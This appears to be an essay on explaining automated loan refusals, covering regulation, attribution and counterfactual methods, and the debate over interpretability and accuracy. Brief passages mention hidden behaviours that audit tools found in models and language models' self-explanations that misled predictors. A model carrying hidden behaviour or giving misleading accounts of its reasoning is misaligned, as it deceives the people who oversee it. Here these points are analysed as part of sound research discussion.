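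The regulator cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear. The regulator also advises against jargon, such as a lender telling an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the recommended version, the lender says that it rejected the application and that the size of the requested loan had the most significant impact. This is much easier to read, but "most significant" still needs a comparison. Without one, the applicant can't tell whether the lender would have approved a slightly smaller loan, or whether the loan was merely larger than most.

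A lender with a genuine trade secret, or a concrete reason to fear that applicants will manipulate the model, may shorten the explanation but not refuse to give one. It has to tell the person that it has left something out and why. For a trade secret, it must also submit the disputed information to the authority or a court, as the Court of Justice requires. Fear of manipulation is often a weak reason. A lender worried that applicants will exaggerate their time in a job can ask for payslips instead of hiding the factor.

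### Models that the regulator thinks nobody can explain well enough

For models in the middle of the scale, the regulator discusses attributions and counterfactuals. It warns that the organisation may have to add information to the output of either technique.

It bases this warning on an interdisciplinary study. In PPC Land's English summary, the study found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for an individual to "control" it. The original word was probably the Dutch *controleren*, which means "check". That fits the explanation's purpose of letting people check whether the lender used accurate data and acted lawfully.

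Neither PPC Land nor Hogan Lovells names the study. One candidate is *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), which discusses both techniques and uses loan decisions as an example. Another is an interdisciplinary report by Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022), which found it unclear what an explanation must contain for a lay person to learn anything from it. Neither summary links either work to the draft, so anyone who wants to rely on the finding should follow the draft's own reference. The study's method also matters. It may have tested explanations on refused applicants, or had lawyers and engineers compare them with the text of the GDPR. Such a comparison can show that information is missing, but not whether people would have used it.

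The regulator is even more pessimistic about opaque models, and thinks no technique yet provides a sufficient explanation. If that is right, a lender that can't explain such a model can't lawfully let it decide alone, however accurate it is. Whether a model is opaque or can be made transparent therefore has serious consequences, but the boundary is vague. Some neural networks are opaque and others can be made transparent, and a new technique could move a model from the first group to the second.

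The regulator also rejects a language model's account of itself, reasoning that the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. If someone asks the model for the square root of 9, it may answer 3 and explain that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to accept the answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced it.

This goes somewhat too far as a general claim about language models, since the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested did help others predict the models' answers on average. But some of the explanations misled every predictor, and a refused applicant could not tell whether hers was one of those. The lender owes an explanation to each applicant, so it isn't enough for its explanations to be informative on average.

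### Which reason comes first

Suppose the lender wants to tell Ana which factor counted most against her. The obvious method is to start with the typical applicant, who has an income of 40,000 euros, five years in the job and a debt ratio of 30%, and substitute Ana's values one at a time. The lender could also start with Ana and substitute the typical values one at a time, or use the Shapley values calculated earlier.

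| Factor | Typical applicant with Ana's value | Shapley value | Ana with the typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −40 | −40 | +40: scores 310, refused |
| Years in job | −30 | −55 | +80: scores 350, approved |
| Debt ratio | −30 | −55 | +80: scores 350, approved |
| Sum | −100 | −150 | +200 |

Income is the largest reason by the first method and the smallest by the other two. All the figures are correct. They differ because of the 50-point penalty, which applies only to someone with both high debt and a short time in the job. The typical applicant has neither, so changing one value never triggers the penalty, and the first method leaves it out. Ana has both, so changing either value removes the penalty, and the last method counts it twice. The Shapley calculation counts it once and splits it between debt and time in the job.

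The choice of method would change what Ana reads in a notice of principal reasons. If the lender gave one reason, it would be her income under the first method, but her debts or her time in the job under the Shapley values. If the lender gave two, the Shapley values would leave income out. A notice that named only income would mislead her about what to change. An extra 10,000 euros a year would still leave her 20 points short, while one more year in the same job would have been enough.

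Lenders in the United States could run into this problem while following official advice. The commentary on Regulation B, the federal rules on refusing credit, lets them compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. If those averages matched the typical applicant's points and the lender overlooked the penalty, income would rank first because it fell 40 points short, while the other factors each fell 30 short. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit score disclosures to list the key factors in order of importance, so a reversal like this one can make a disclosure wrong.

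The lender could list the penalty as a separate reason instead of dividing it. Compared with the typical applicant, Ana lost 50 points for the combination of high debt and a short time in the job, 40 for income, 30 for time in the job and 30 for debt. These four reasons account for all 150 points, and the commentary recommends no more than four. This works for a model with one known interaction, but not for one with hundreds.

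If the notice has room for only a ranking, the last column of the table suits a refused applicant best, because it starts from her actual situation and shows which single difference would have got her the loan. The first column is about somebody else. But the lender shouldn't invite her to add up the figures in the last column, since they count the penalty twice.

### When explanation methods disagree

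Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of conflict in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 (84%) said they often encountered conflicting explanations. The researchers then compared six post hoc methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, including one of German credit records. The methods often differed on which factors mattered most and in what order.

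One of Krishna and colleagues' measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* factors that two methods have in common. For Ana, the first method ranks income first, with debt and years in the job tied for second. The top two Shapley values are for debt and years in the job. Whichever of the tied factors is counted, the top-two lists share one factor, so feature agreement is 50%. For the top three it is 100%, even though the order is reversed, because the model has only three factors. They therefore also measure whether shared factors have the same rank and sign.

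When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, they often used ad hoc rules, such as preferring a method they already knew. Such rules are a poor basis for a legal notice, and they let a dishonest lender try several methods and send whichever list of reasons looks least embarrassing. A lender can prevent this by choosing the method and the reference applicant before it sees any cases, and recording why it chose them.

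Disagreement alone doesn't show that any method is wrong. The table of Ana's reasons contains three correct answers to different questions. A lender needs to know whether the reasons a method gives affect the model's output. The US research organisation FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford investigated this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), testing tools from seven companies and open-source tools on consumer lending models. Some tools reliably found factors related to the models' refusals, even for complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people chose and used the tools.

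FinRegLab's conclusion sounds more hopeful than the Dutch regulator's, but the two are compatible because they apply different standards. An American notice has to name a few factors that actually affected the decision. The Dutch regulator wants people to be able to check the decision, so they also need their own data, the steps in the decision and the link between the two. A tool that picks four accurate reasons could therefore satisfy the American rule without giving a Dutch applicant enough information to check the decision.

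### Counterfactuals as legal explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals partly to avoid choosing among accounts of a model's internal logic. A counterfactual describes how a decision depended on facts outside the model, such as a person's income, so the recipient needs no technical knowledge. They wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result.

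In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) examine what must be true for such explanations to work. They treat counterfactuals and the principal reasons given under American law together, since both highlight a few factors and withhold the rest. They mainly object that changing a factor in the model may not correspond to anything a person can do.

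For example, Ana's counterfactual about income was that she would have got the loan if she earned 45,000 euros a year "and nothing else changed". The most likely way for her to earn that much is to take a new job, which would reduce her years in the job from two to zero. If her debt ratio stayed at 40%, she would score 310 and the lender would refuse her again.

Whether the ratio stays the same depends on how the lender calculates it. Suppose the lender divides yearly repayments by income, so Ana's 40% means she repays 12,000 euros a year. A raise in her present job would then lower the ratio as well. At an income of about 34,300 euros, the same repayments come to just under 35%, the penalty disappears and she scores about 352. She would need a raise of 4,300 euros, not 15,000. In both cases, the original counterfactual is true of the formula but would be bad advice.

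Their other objections concern what the calculation leaves out:

- A program that looks for the smallest change can weigh euros against years by the spread of each factor in past data, but that doesn't measure how hard the change would be for Ana.
- A change made for the lender's sake affects the rest of a person's life. Ana could use all her savings to reduce her debts and then be unable to pay for a car repair.
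- The model may change. If the lender raised its pass mark to 340 while Ana waited for her third year in the job, her 330 points would no longer be enough.
- Many decisions are not a simple yes or no. If the interest rate depends on the score, the smallest change that gets Ana a loan may get her the most expensive one.

A lender could give Ana better advice if it knew more about her life. Barocas and his colleagues find this paradoxical, because counterfactuals are supposed to respect her autonomy, yet the lender would have to intrude on her privacy or decide for her which changes were reasonable. Choosing which changes to highlight also gives the lender power over her. For example, it could recommend whichever change earned it the most money.

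These objections show that a program can't find the one best counterfactual unless someone makes a value judgement. They are weaker against giving several counterfactuals and stating what each assumes. The lender can say how it calculates the debt ratio, warn that a new job resets the applicant's years in their current job, and give the date the figures were correct. It could even promise to honour those figures for a year. Switching to principal reasons wouldn't help, since "income too low" hides the same choices and leaves out the amount.

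A program that shows people only the changes they can make can hide the factors that matter most for challenging a decision. In a Finnish case that PPC Land reports from the Dutch draft, a man whom a lender had automatically refused asked for an explanation. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. These counterfactuals were useless as advice but extremely useful for challenging the decision, and the case led to a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms.

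### What the recipient needs

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to explanation, which covers both kinds of information. She bases this right on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. This includes planning ahead, as when Ana decides whether to wait a year before applying again, and contesting past decisions, as when she complains that the lender recorded the wrong starting date or used an unfair rule.

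Vredenburgh's argument applies to institutions that have power over people and that people can't easily avoid. A lender might reply that Ana is free to go elsewhere. That is fair if other lenders assess applicants differently, but not if they all buy scores from the same agency.

On her view, people need to know how the rules and the facts led to a decision, and what is supposed to justify the rules. An attribution gives part of how the decision was reached, but neither an attribution nor a counterfactual gives the justification for the rules.

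European courts have mostly dealt with the first. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) examine decisions by courts and data protection authorities across the EU and find recurring disputes over which decisions the right covers, how much an organisation must explain, and how to weigh that against trade secrets and other people's interests. They expect similar disputes about the AI Act, whose right to explanation leaves many of the same questions open.

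In 2021 the Amsterdam district court ordered the taxi app Ola to disclose the main criteria behind automated deductions from drivers' earnings, and the role of those criteria in the decisions, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful. This is close to what the Dutch regulator now recommends. The order's purpose also provides a better test of an explanation than a list of required contents, because a lender can ask whether its letter would enable someone to find a particular mistake.

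Judges can also enforce the duty when a first answer is inadequate. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, after the Court of Justice ruled against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an Austrian court ordered a credit agency in May 2025 to supply proper information within four weeks. Someone like Ana may still have to go to court to get that information, and she may no longer need the loan by the time she receives it.

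### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Even a perfect account of how the lender reached its decision doesn't show that the decision was right. The explanation the Finnish applicant received was damaging because it was accurate. A post hoc method can at best show which facts the model used and how, but it can't justify using them.

Suppose again that repayment records support the penalty only above a debt ratio of 40%. Ana's ratio is exactly 40%, so the lender had no good reason to take 50 points from her. Its letter could describe the penalty accurately, and the penalty would still be unjustified.

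Yet even without the penalty, which took more points from Ana's score than any other factor, she would score 320, 10 points too few for the loan. A letter that presented the penalty as *the* reason for the refusal would mislead her about what she had to prove. If she contested only the penalty, she could win the argument and still not get the loan. She would need to find another 10 points, perhaps by showing that the lender had understated her income by 2,500 euros.

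The lender can justify the penalty only with evidence and argument from outside the model, such as repayment records and a reason to think the pattern will continue. Under the GDPR, it may have to produce these for a regulator even if it doesn't send them to Ana. SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling* quotes the Norwegian data protection authority as saying that an organisation must be able to explain and document that it processes data according to the rules. The authority can ask for a demonstration of the system if it suspects that the organisation's account is wrong or that an algorithm produces discriminatory results.

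A regulator can judge the records better than Ana, who sees only one case. But Ana can also use the lender's reasoning. If she knows that the lender penalises borrowers who are new to their jobs because their incomes tend to be unstable, she can reply that she left a job of fifteen years for a better one. Without knowing the purpose of the rule, she could not tell that this fact was relevant. The employee who reviews her application also needs to know the purpose to decide whether she is an exception.

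### A letter to Ana

The letter below assumes that software refused Ana, that the lender measures her debts in a way that doesn't depend on her income, and that its records support the penalty. The first layer gives the decision, the main reasons and her rights:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer program made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. Your debt ratio and your short time in your current job had the greatest effect. The program would have approved your application if either one had matched a typical applicant's. A typical income alone would not have changed the decision. You have the right to have an employee review the decision, to give us your point of view and to contest the result. Our review team will help you do this. You also have the right to complain to the data protection authority.

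The second layer lets her check the data and the arithmetic:

| What the program used | Your details | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points, the same for everyone | | 300 |
| Yearly income | 30,000 euros | +120 |
| Time in your current job | 2 years | +20 |
| Debt ratio | 40% | −120 |
| Debt ratio above 35% with less than 3 years in the job | Applies to you | −50 |
| Your score | | 270 |
| Score needed for approval | | 330 |

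> Please tell us if any of these details is wrong.
>
> On the day we decided, we would have approved your application if you had been in your job for three years, had a debt ratio of 35%, or had an income of 45,000 euros. Any one of these would have been enough, with your other details unchanged. If you change jobs, your time in the job starts again from zero. We review the program every year, so we can't promise that these figures will apply in the future.
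>
> We take off the 50 points because our past customers with high debts and a short time in the job missed payments more often. If your situation is different, you can tell the employee who reviews your application.

The first layer states the comparison behind "the greatest effect", which the Dutch regulator's sample sentence does not. The second layer reveals most of the formula, so a lender that needs to keep its formula secret might replace the points with a description of each factor's effect. If the lender divided repayments by income, it would also have to change the 45,000 euros to about 34,300.

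A lender with a complex model couldn't fill in the points column so simply. It could put Shapley values there, but it would have to describe the reference applicant and say that the values summarise the model's calculation rather than reproduce it. It would also have to check any counterfactual by running the model on the changed data, which is easy even when nobody can follow the calculation.

The regulator recommends that organisations evaluate their explanations regularly and ask for feedback. Feedback alone is a weak test, as the experiments on prediction and reliance showed. The lender could instead give volunteers a file on an invented applicant and a letter containing a wrong starting date, and count how many notice the error. It could then ask them whether the applicant would get the loan after moving to a better-paid job, and compare their answers with the model's.

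## Choosing when the purposes conflict, and when interpretability is not needed

A developer could not use the letter to Ana to repair the loan model, because it contains no repayment records and doesn't show how other applicants fare on either side of the penalty's threshold. A letter that included all this would be useless to Ana. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a formula with only eight factors predicted the model's outputs less accurately than people who saw no formula.

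### Separate explanations, one model

The lender can write a separate explanation for each reader, but then has to keep the explanations consistent with the model and with each other. Suppose the developers raise the penalty's threshold to "above 40%" but nobody updates the letters. An applicant with Ana's details would score 320, but the points in their letter would still add up to 270.

A program can catch such mistakes if every explanation comes from the version of the model that made the decision. It can add up the points and compare the total with the real score. Before the lender tells Ana that three years in the job would have been enough, it can also resubmit her application with that change and check that the model approves it.

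Readers also need explanations based on the same comparison. Income can rank first or last among Ana's reasons, depending on the method. If her letter used one method and the screen of the officer reviewing her case used another, she and the officer would misunderstand each other.

The purposes can also conflict within one person's job. Seeing the two-factor apartment formula helped people predict the model but made them worse at correcting it. A lender could teach loan officers its model's formula during training, then show them only a warning about unusual applications when they decide. A similar warning helped in the experiments, but nobody there tested it together with training on the formula.

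### Short explanations and faithful ones

Suppose the lender publishes its formula without the 50-point penalty because the shorter version is easier to remember. The short formula gives the wrong decision for anyone who triggers the penalty and would otherwise score between 330 and 379. If 40 of 1,000 applicants are in that position, the short formula still matches 96% of the lender's decisions. But the lender refused all 40, and refused applicants are the people most likely to read the formula. If the lender refused 400 people in total, the short formula is wrong for one in ten of them.

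Rudin objects to approximate explanations for this reason. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, readers can't tell whether their own case is in the other 10%, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

An explanation can be short and exactly true if it covers less, as each of Ana's counterfactuals does, but other applicants learn little from them. An auditor who has to predict decisions for every applicant needs the full formula, however long it is.

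### Disclosure and gaming

Rudin doubts that a lender should keep its rules secret for fear that people will satisfy them without becoming better borrowers. She argues that people can usually game a system only because its designers chose poor measures, and that improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy.

That is right as an aim, but even a sensible measure such as debt can be easy to get around. Suppose Ana borrows privately from her brother to pay off part of a registered loan. She owes as much as before, but the lender can't see the private loan, so her recorded debt ratio falls from 40% to 35% and her score rises from 270 to 335.

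The risk is greater in fraud detection, where many of the warning signs are by-products of fraud. A criminal who learns that the bank looks for applications sent at night can commit the same fraud by applying in the morning.

The lender can check what applicants tell it, and can give the full formula to auditors while telling applicants only about their own cases. This limits gaming but doesn't prevent it, since Ana needed only her own counterfactual. After disclosing more, the lender can watch for a rise in missed payments among people who score just above the pass mark. If people with much higher scores repay as reliably as before, gaming is a likely cause. (Trade secrets raise a separate problem, which the law handles differently in different countries.)

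### Whether readable models are less accurate

The most commonly cited conflict is between interpretability and accuracy. If readable models predict worse, some applicants get wrong decisions so that others can have better explanations. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She makes the claim mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income.

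Some of her evidence comes from direct comparisons. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to forecast reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. On records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 contest on credit data from FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted just as well as black boxes.

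Longer forms also lead to more typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist. When data is limited, many different models may come close to the best accuracy. She calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This makes it reasonable to look for a simple model, but doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular lender.

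She argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and in their assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

#### Evidence from other researchers

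Several broader comparisons support her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate by only a limited amount.

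An average across datasets can hide how much performance a readable model loses on one of them. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 out of 1 on one dataset, close to the 0.716 of XGBoost, a black box that adds up many small decision trees. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.476 and XGBoost 0.942. A single decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.844 there, so switching to it would have closed most of the gap.

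The right readable method is hard to pick in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas did best when the task was to predict a number. For yes/no tasks like loan approval, no method was reliably better than the others, and a dataset's properties were little help in choosing one. If a lender tries one readable model and it performs poorly, the lender therefore can't conclude that readable models in general are less accurate.

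The strongest evidence against Rudin comes from newer black boxes. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates for a public benchmark to which developers can submit new models. The table gives some results from October 2026, as *TabAbax* (2026) reports them. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines the gap on one dataset as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{method's error} - \text{lowest error of any method}}{\text{method's error}}$$

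and the benchmark averages this over the datasets.

| Method | Readable? | Average gap | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | No | 3.3% | 1,948 |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 4.4% | 1,957 |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 18.1% | 1,336 |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Yes | 21.2% | 1,220 |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 34.6% | 949 |

An explainable boosting machine is a generalised additive model with terms for some pairs of factors, so it could represent the loan model's penalty. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) likens additive models to the scorecards that lenders already use. LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular are foundation models for tables, which are large networks trained in advance that can make predictions from a new table without retraining. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the benchmark's top ten now consists entirely of such models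 and automated systems highly optimised for accuracy.

Elo ratings predict how often one method beats another. XGBoost leads the explainable boosting machine by 116 points, so it should win on about two datasets in three. LimiX-2 leads by 728 points, so it should win on more than 98% of datasets.

Suppose a lender's explainable boosting machine ranks a borrower who repays above one who doesn't 80% of the time, so its error is 20%. If the average gaps applied exactly to this lender's data, XGBoost would rank 80.8% of such pairs correctly and LimiX-2 83.7%. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well against the kinds of black box she was writing about in 2018, provided that the readable model is a modern one. But the newest models outperform readable ones on these datasets by a margin that is no longer negligible.

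A lender still can't rely on the benchmark to decide what to do. It excludes data that change over time, such as loans made before and after a recession. It also tests models on a fixed set of data, so it leaves out the gains that Rudin's team made by reading a model and correcting the data. The linear model's poor result is especially weak evidence against Rudin, because she claims simple models do well after people have prepared the data carefully.

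#### Language models

Rudin's argument does not apply straightforwardly to language models, because the meaning of a word in a text depends on the words around it, whereas "income" means the same thing in every row of a table of loan applications. A short formula with a weight for each word would give "the bank refused Ana" and "Ana refused the bank" the same score. Such a formula may be adequate for sorting film reviews, but it can't write a letter or answer a medical question.

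The argument about many equally good models is also weaker for language models. A model that answers questions about law, cooking and chemistry has to contain so much information that nobody could read all of it, even if every part were readable. There may be many equally good language models, none of them small enough to understand. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with known examples and are about as accurate as the original networks, but no readable system matches the leading language models at general writing and conversation.

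Sarkar, of Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, thinks explanations may never catch up with the complexity of the largest models, but that this is less of a problem than it seems. He points out that models can be useful even when both they and their explanations are wrong. This is less reassuring when the stakes are high, as in a loan decision, than when someone is using a model to draft an email.

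The lender could use a readable model to decide on Ana's application and a language model to draft her letter. The decision would then not depend on anything inside the language model, and a program could check the draft's figures against the loan model.

### The case for doing without interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that other methods can often achieve what people want from interpretability. Pedeferri (2021) summarises her paper in *Against Interpretability*. The lender, for example, can find out whether its model disadvantages women by comparing the approval rates of men and women who later repaid equally well on similar loans. It can find out when officers should rely on the model by measuring how often the model was right about each type of applicant.

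Experiments give this view some support. Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw the model's confidence decided about as well as people who also saw explanations. In *AuditBench*, the three tools that found the most hidden behaviours needed no access to the model's internals.

But people have to know what to test, as the hidden bonus for applying on paper showed. Anyone who looks at a readable model can see such a bonus, even if they suspected something else.

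In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London went further, arguing that in medicine tested accuracy matters more than explanation, because doctors often don't know why effective treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long removed more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that it made no difference. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed, and London thinks the hospital needs evidence of a benefit that makes up for this.

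In London's reading of the asthma case, the rule correctly predicted what happened under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose, deciding who needed that care. He proposes approving a model only for the use in which it has proved accurate, as regulators do with drugs.

#### Tests cover only the conditions tried

The asthma case also shows a difficulty with this remedy. To test whether it could safely use the model to decide whom to send home, the hospital would have had to send some patients home, including some with asthma. The doctors avoided that experiment because they could read the rule.

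Rudin describes a chest x-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of x-ray machine and not the patient's illness. Such a network can pass every test at one hospital and fail at another that uses portable machines differently. More testing helps if someone thinks to include the second hospital, and understanding the model can show which hospital that is.

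How much this matters depends on how quickly the lender finds out about mistakes. If a model forecasts the number of calls to the lender's helpline, the lender learns the next day whether it was right. If a model approves five-year loans, a recession could arrive before the lender discovers that the model works only in good times. Readable models fail in recessions too, as London could reply, but an officer who sees that a formula gives no weight to an applicant's industry can at least ask what would happen if that industry collapsed.

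#### What an accurate lender still owes Ana

Even if the model's error rate is low, Ana's refusal may be one of the errors. If the lender recorded the wrong starting date for her job, the model's accuracy on 99% of other applicants doesn't help her. This is why Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on people's interest in representing themselves, which no level of accuracy satisfies.

Krishnan's approach suggests a partial answer. The lender could send Ana her data and offer her a human review without explaining the model. She might notice the wrong date but not think it worth a complaint unless she knew that a third year would have changed the result. The reviewer would not know where to look either.

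London's argument is also weakest in lending. A doctor and a patient normally want the same thing, and the patient can refuse the drug, but a lender's interests differ from Ana's, and she can't reject its decision to deny her a loan. Even in medicine, accuracy is not the only consideration. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* considers patients' autonomy and justice as well as benefit and harm when it examines explainability.

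Interpretability is therefore least needed when errors do little harm, people discover them quickly, conditions are stable and no individual is entitled to an explanation. The helpline forecast meets all four conditions, while automatic loan refusals meet at most one.

### One goal or several

If interpretability had a single underlying goal, the lender could settle such questions with one measure. The two main candidates are prediction and action. Prediction is open to the objections about rare exceptions and second black boxes. Orgad and colleagues use action as their standard, judging interpretability research by whether it changes what people do.

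Much of what interpretability is for can be described as prediction. The officer has to predict when the model will be wrong, the developer what a repair will do, and Ana what will happen if she waits a year. But these predictions are about different things, and the apartment experiments showed that someone can be good at one and bad at another. A test would still have to specify what the person is predicting, so most of the separate purposes would remain. Ana also can't learn from any prediction whether the penalty is fair.

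Action has the opposite problem, because almost any explanation can change what people do, and a persuasive but false one may change it more than a true one. The goal has to be better decisions, but a lender that wants fewer defaults and an applicant who wants a fair hearing have different ideas of what better means. Ana may also want to know why the lender refused her even when she can do nothing about it.

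All the purposes require facts about how the same model turns inputs into outputs, although they have no common scale for ranking explanations. The 50-point penalty matters to Ana, the auditor who forecasts decisions, the officer who considers an exception and the developer who checks the threshold, and a false account of it could mislead any of them. Lipton's list of distinct aims suggests a more sceptical view, that the purposes share only a name, which goes too far.

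### The lender's choice

The views lead to different advice if the lender has to choose between a readable model that gets 1,000 of every 10,000 decisions wrong and a black box that gets 900 wrong.

| What matters most | Advice to the lender |
|---|---|
| Readable models for serious decisions (Rudin) | Improve the data and try other readable models before accepting that the gap is real |
| Tested accuracy (London's view, extended to lending) | Use the black box, but only for the kinds of loan and applicant on which it has proved accurate |
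| Reaching the same ends by other means (Krishnan) | Use the black box if audits, data checks and appeals do what explanations were supposed to do |
| Prediction | Use the model whose decisions people forecast better, including in rare and harmful cases |
| Action | Use the model with which officers, developers and applicants make better decisions |
| Separate purposes | Test each purpose separately, and decide which failures are unacceptable |

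The readable model's 100 extra mistakes do real harm, including denying loans to people like Ana who should have got them. But that figure compares the models working alone. The readable model would still do better overall if officers, developers and applicants corrected over 100 more mistakes with it than with the black box. The experiments on reliance are a reason not to assume they would, so the lender should test both models on a sample of applications and count the mistakes that remain after people have made their corrections.

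Rudin has proposed two rules that would affect this choice. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. It would not apply here unless the lender could build a readable model that matched the black box. The other, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are. A regulator could then at least see that the lender was giving up readability for 100 fewer mistakes in 10,000, and judge whether that was worthwhile.

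The lender can also use the black box to improve the readable model, without using it to make decisions. Rudin accepts black boxes as a way to find out what accuracy is possible. Suppose the two models' results differ most often for people who have recently changed employer but not occupation. The developers could add years in the occupation to the readable model and test it again. If that cut the readable model's mistakes from 1,000 to 920, the lender would have most of the black box's advantage in accuracy and could still tell every applicant exactly how it reached the decision. If no such change helped, the case for the black box would be much stronger, but in the European Union the lender would still have to be able to explain each automated refusal.
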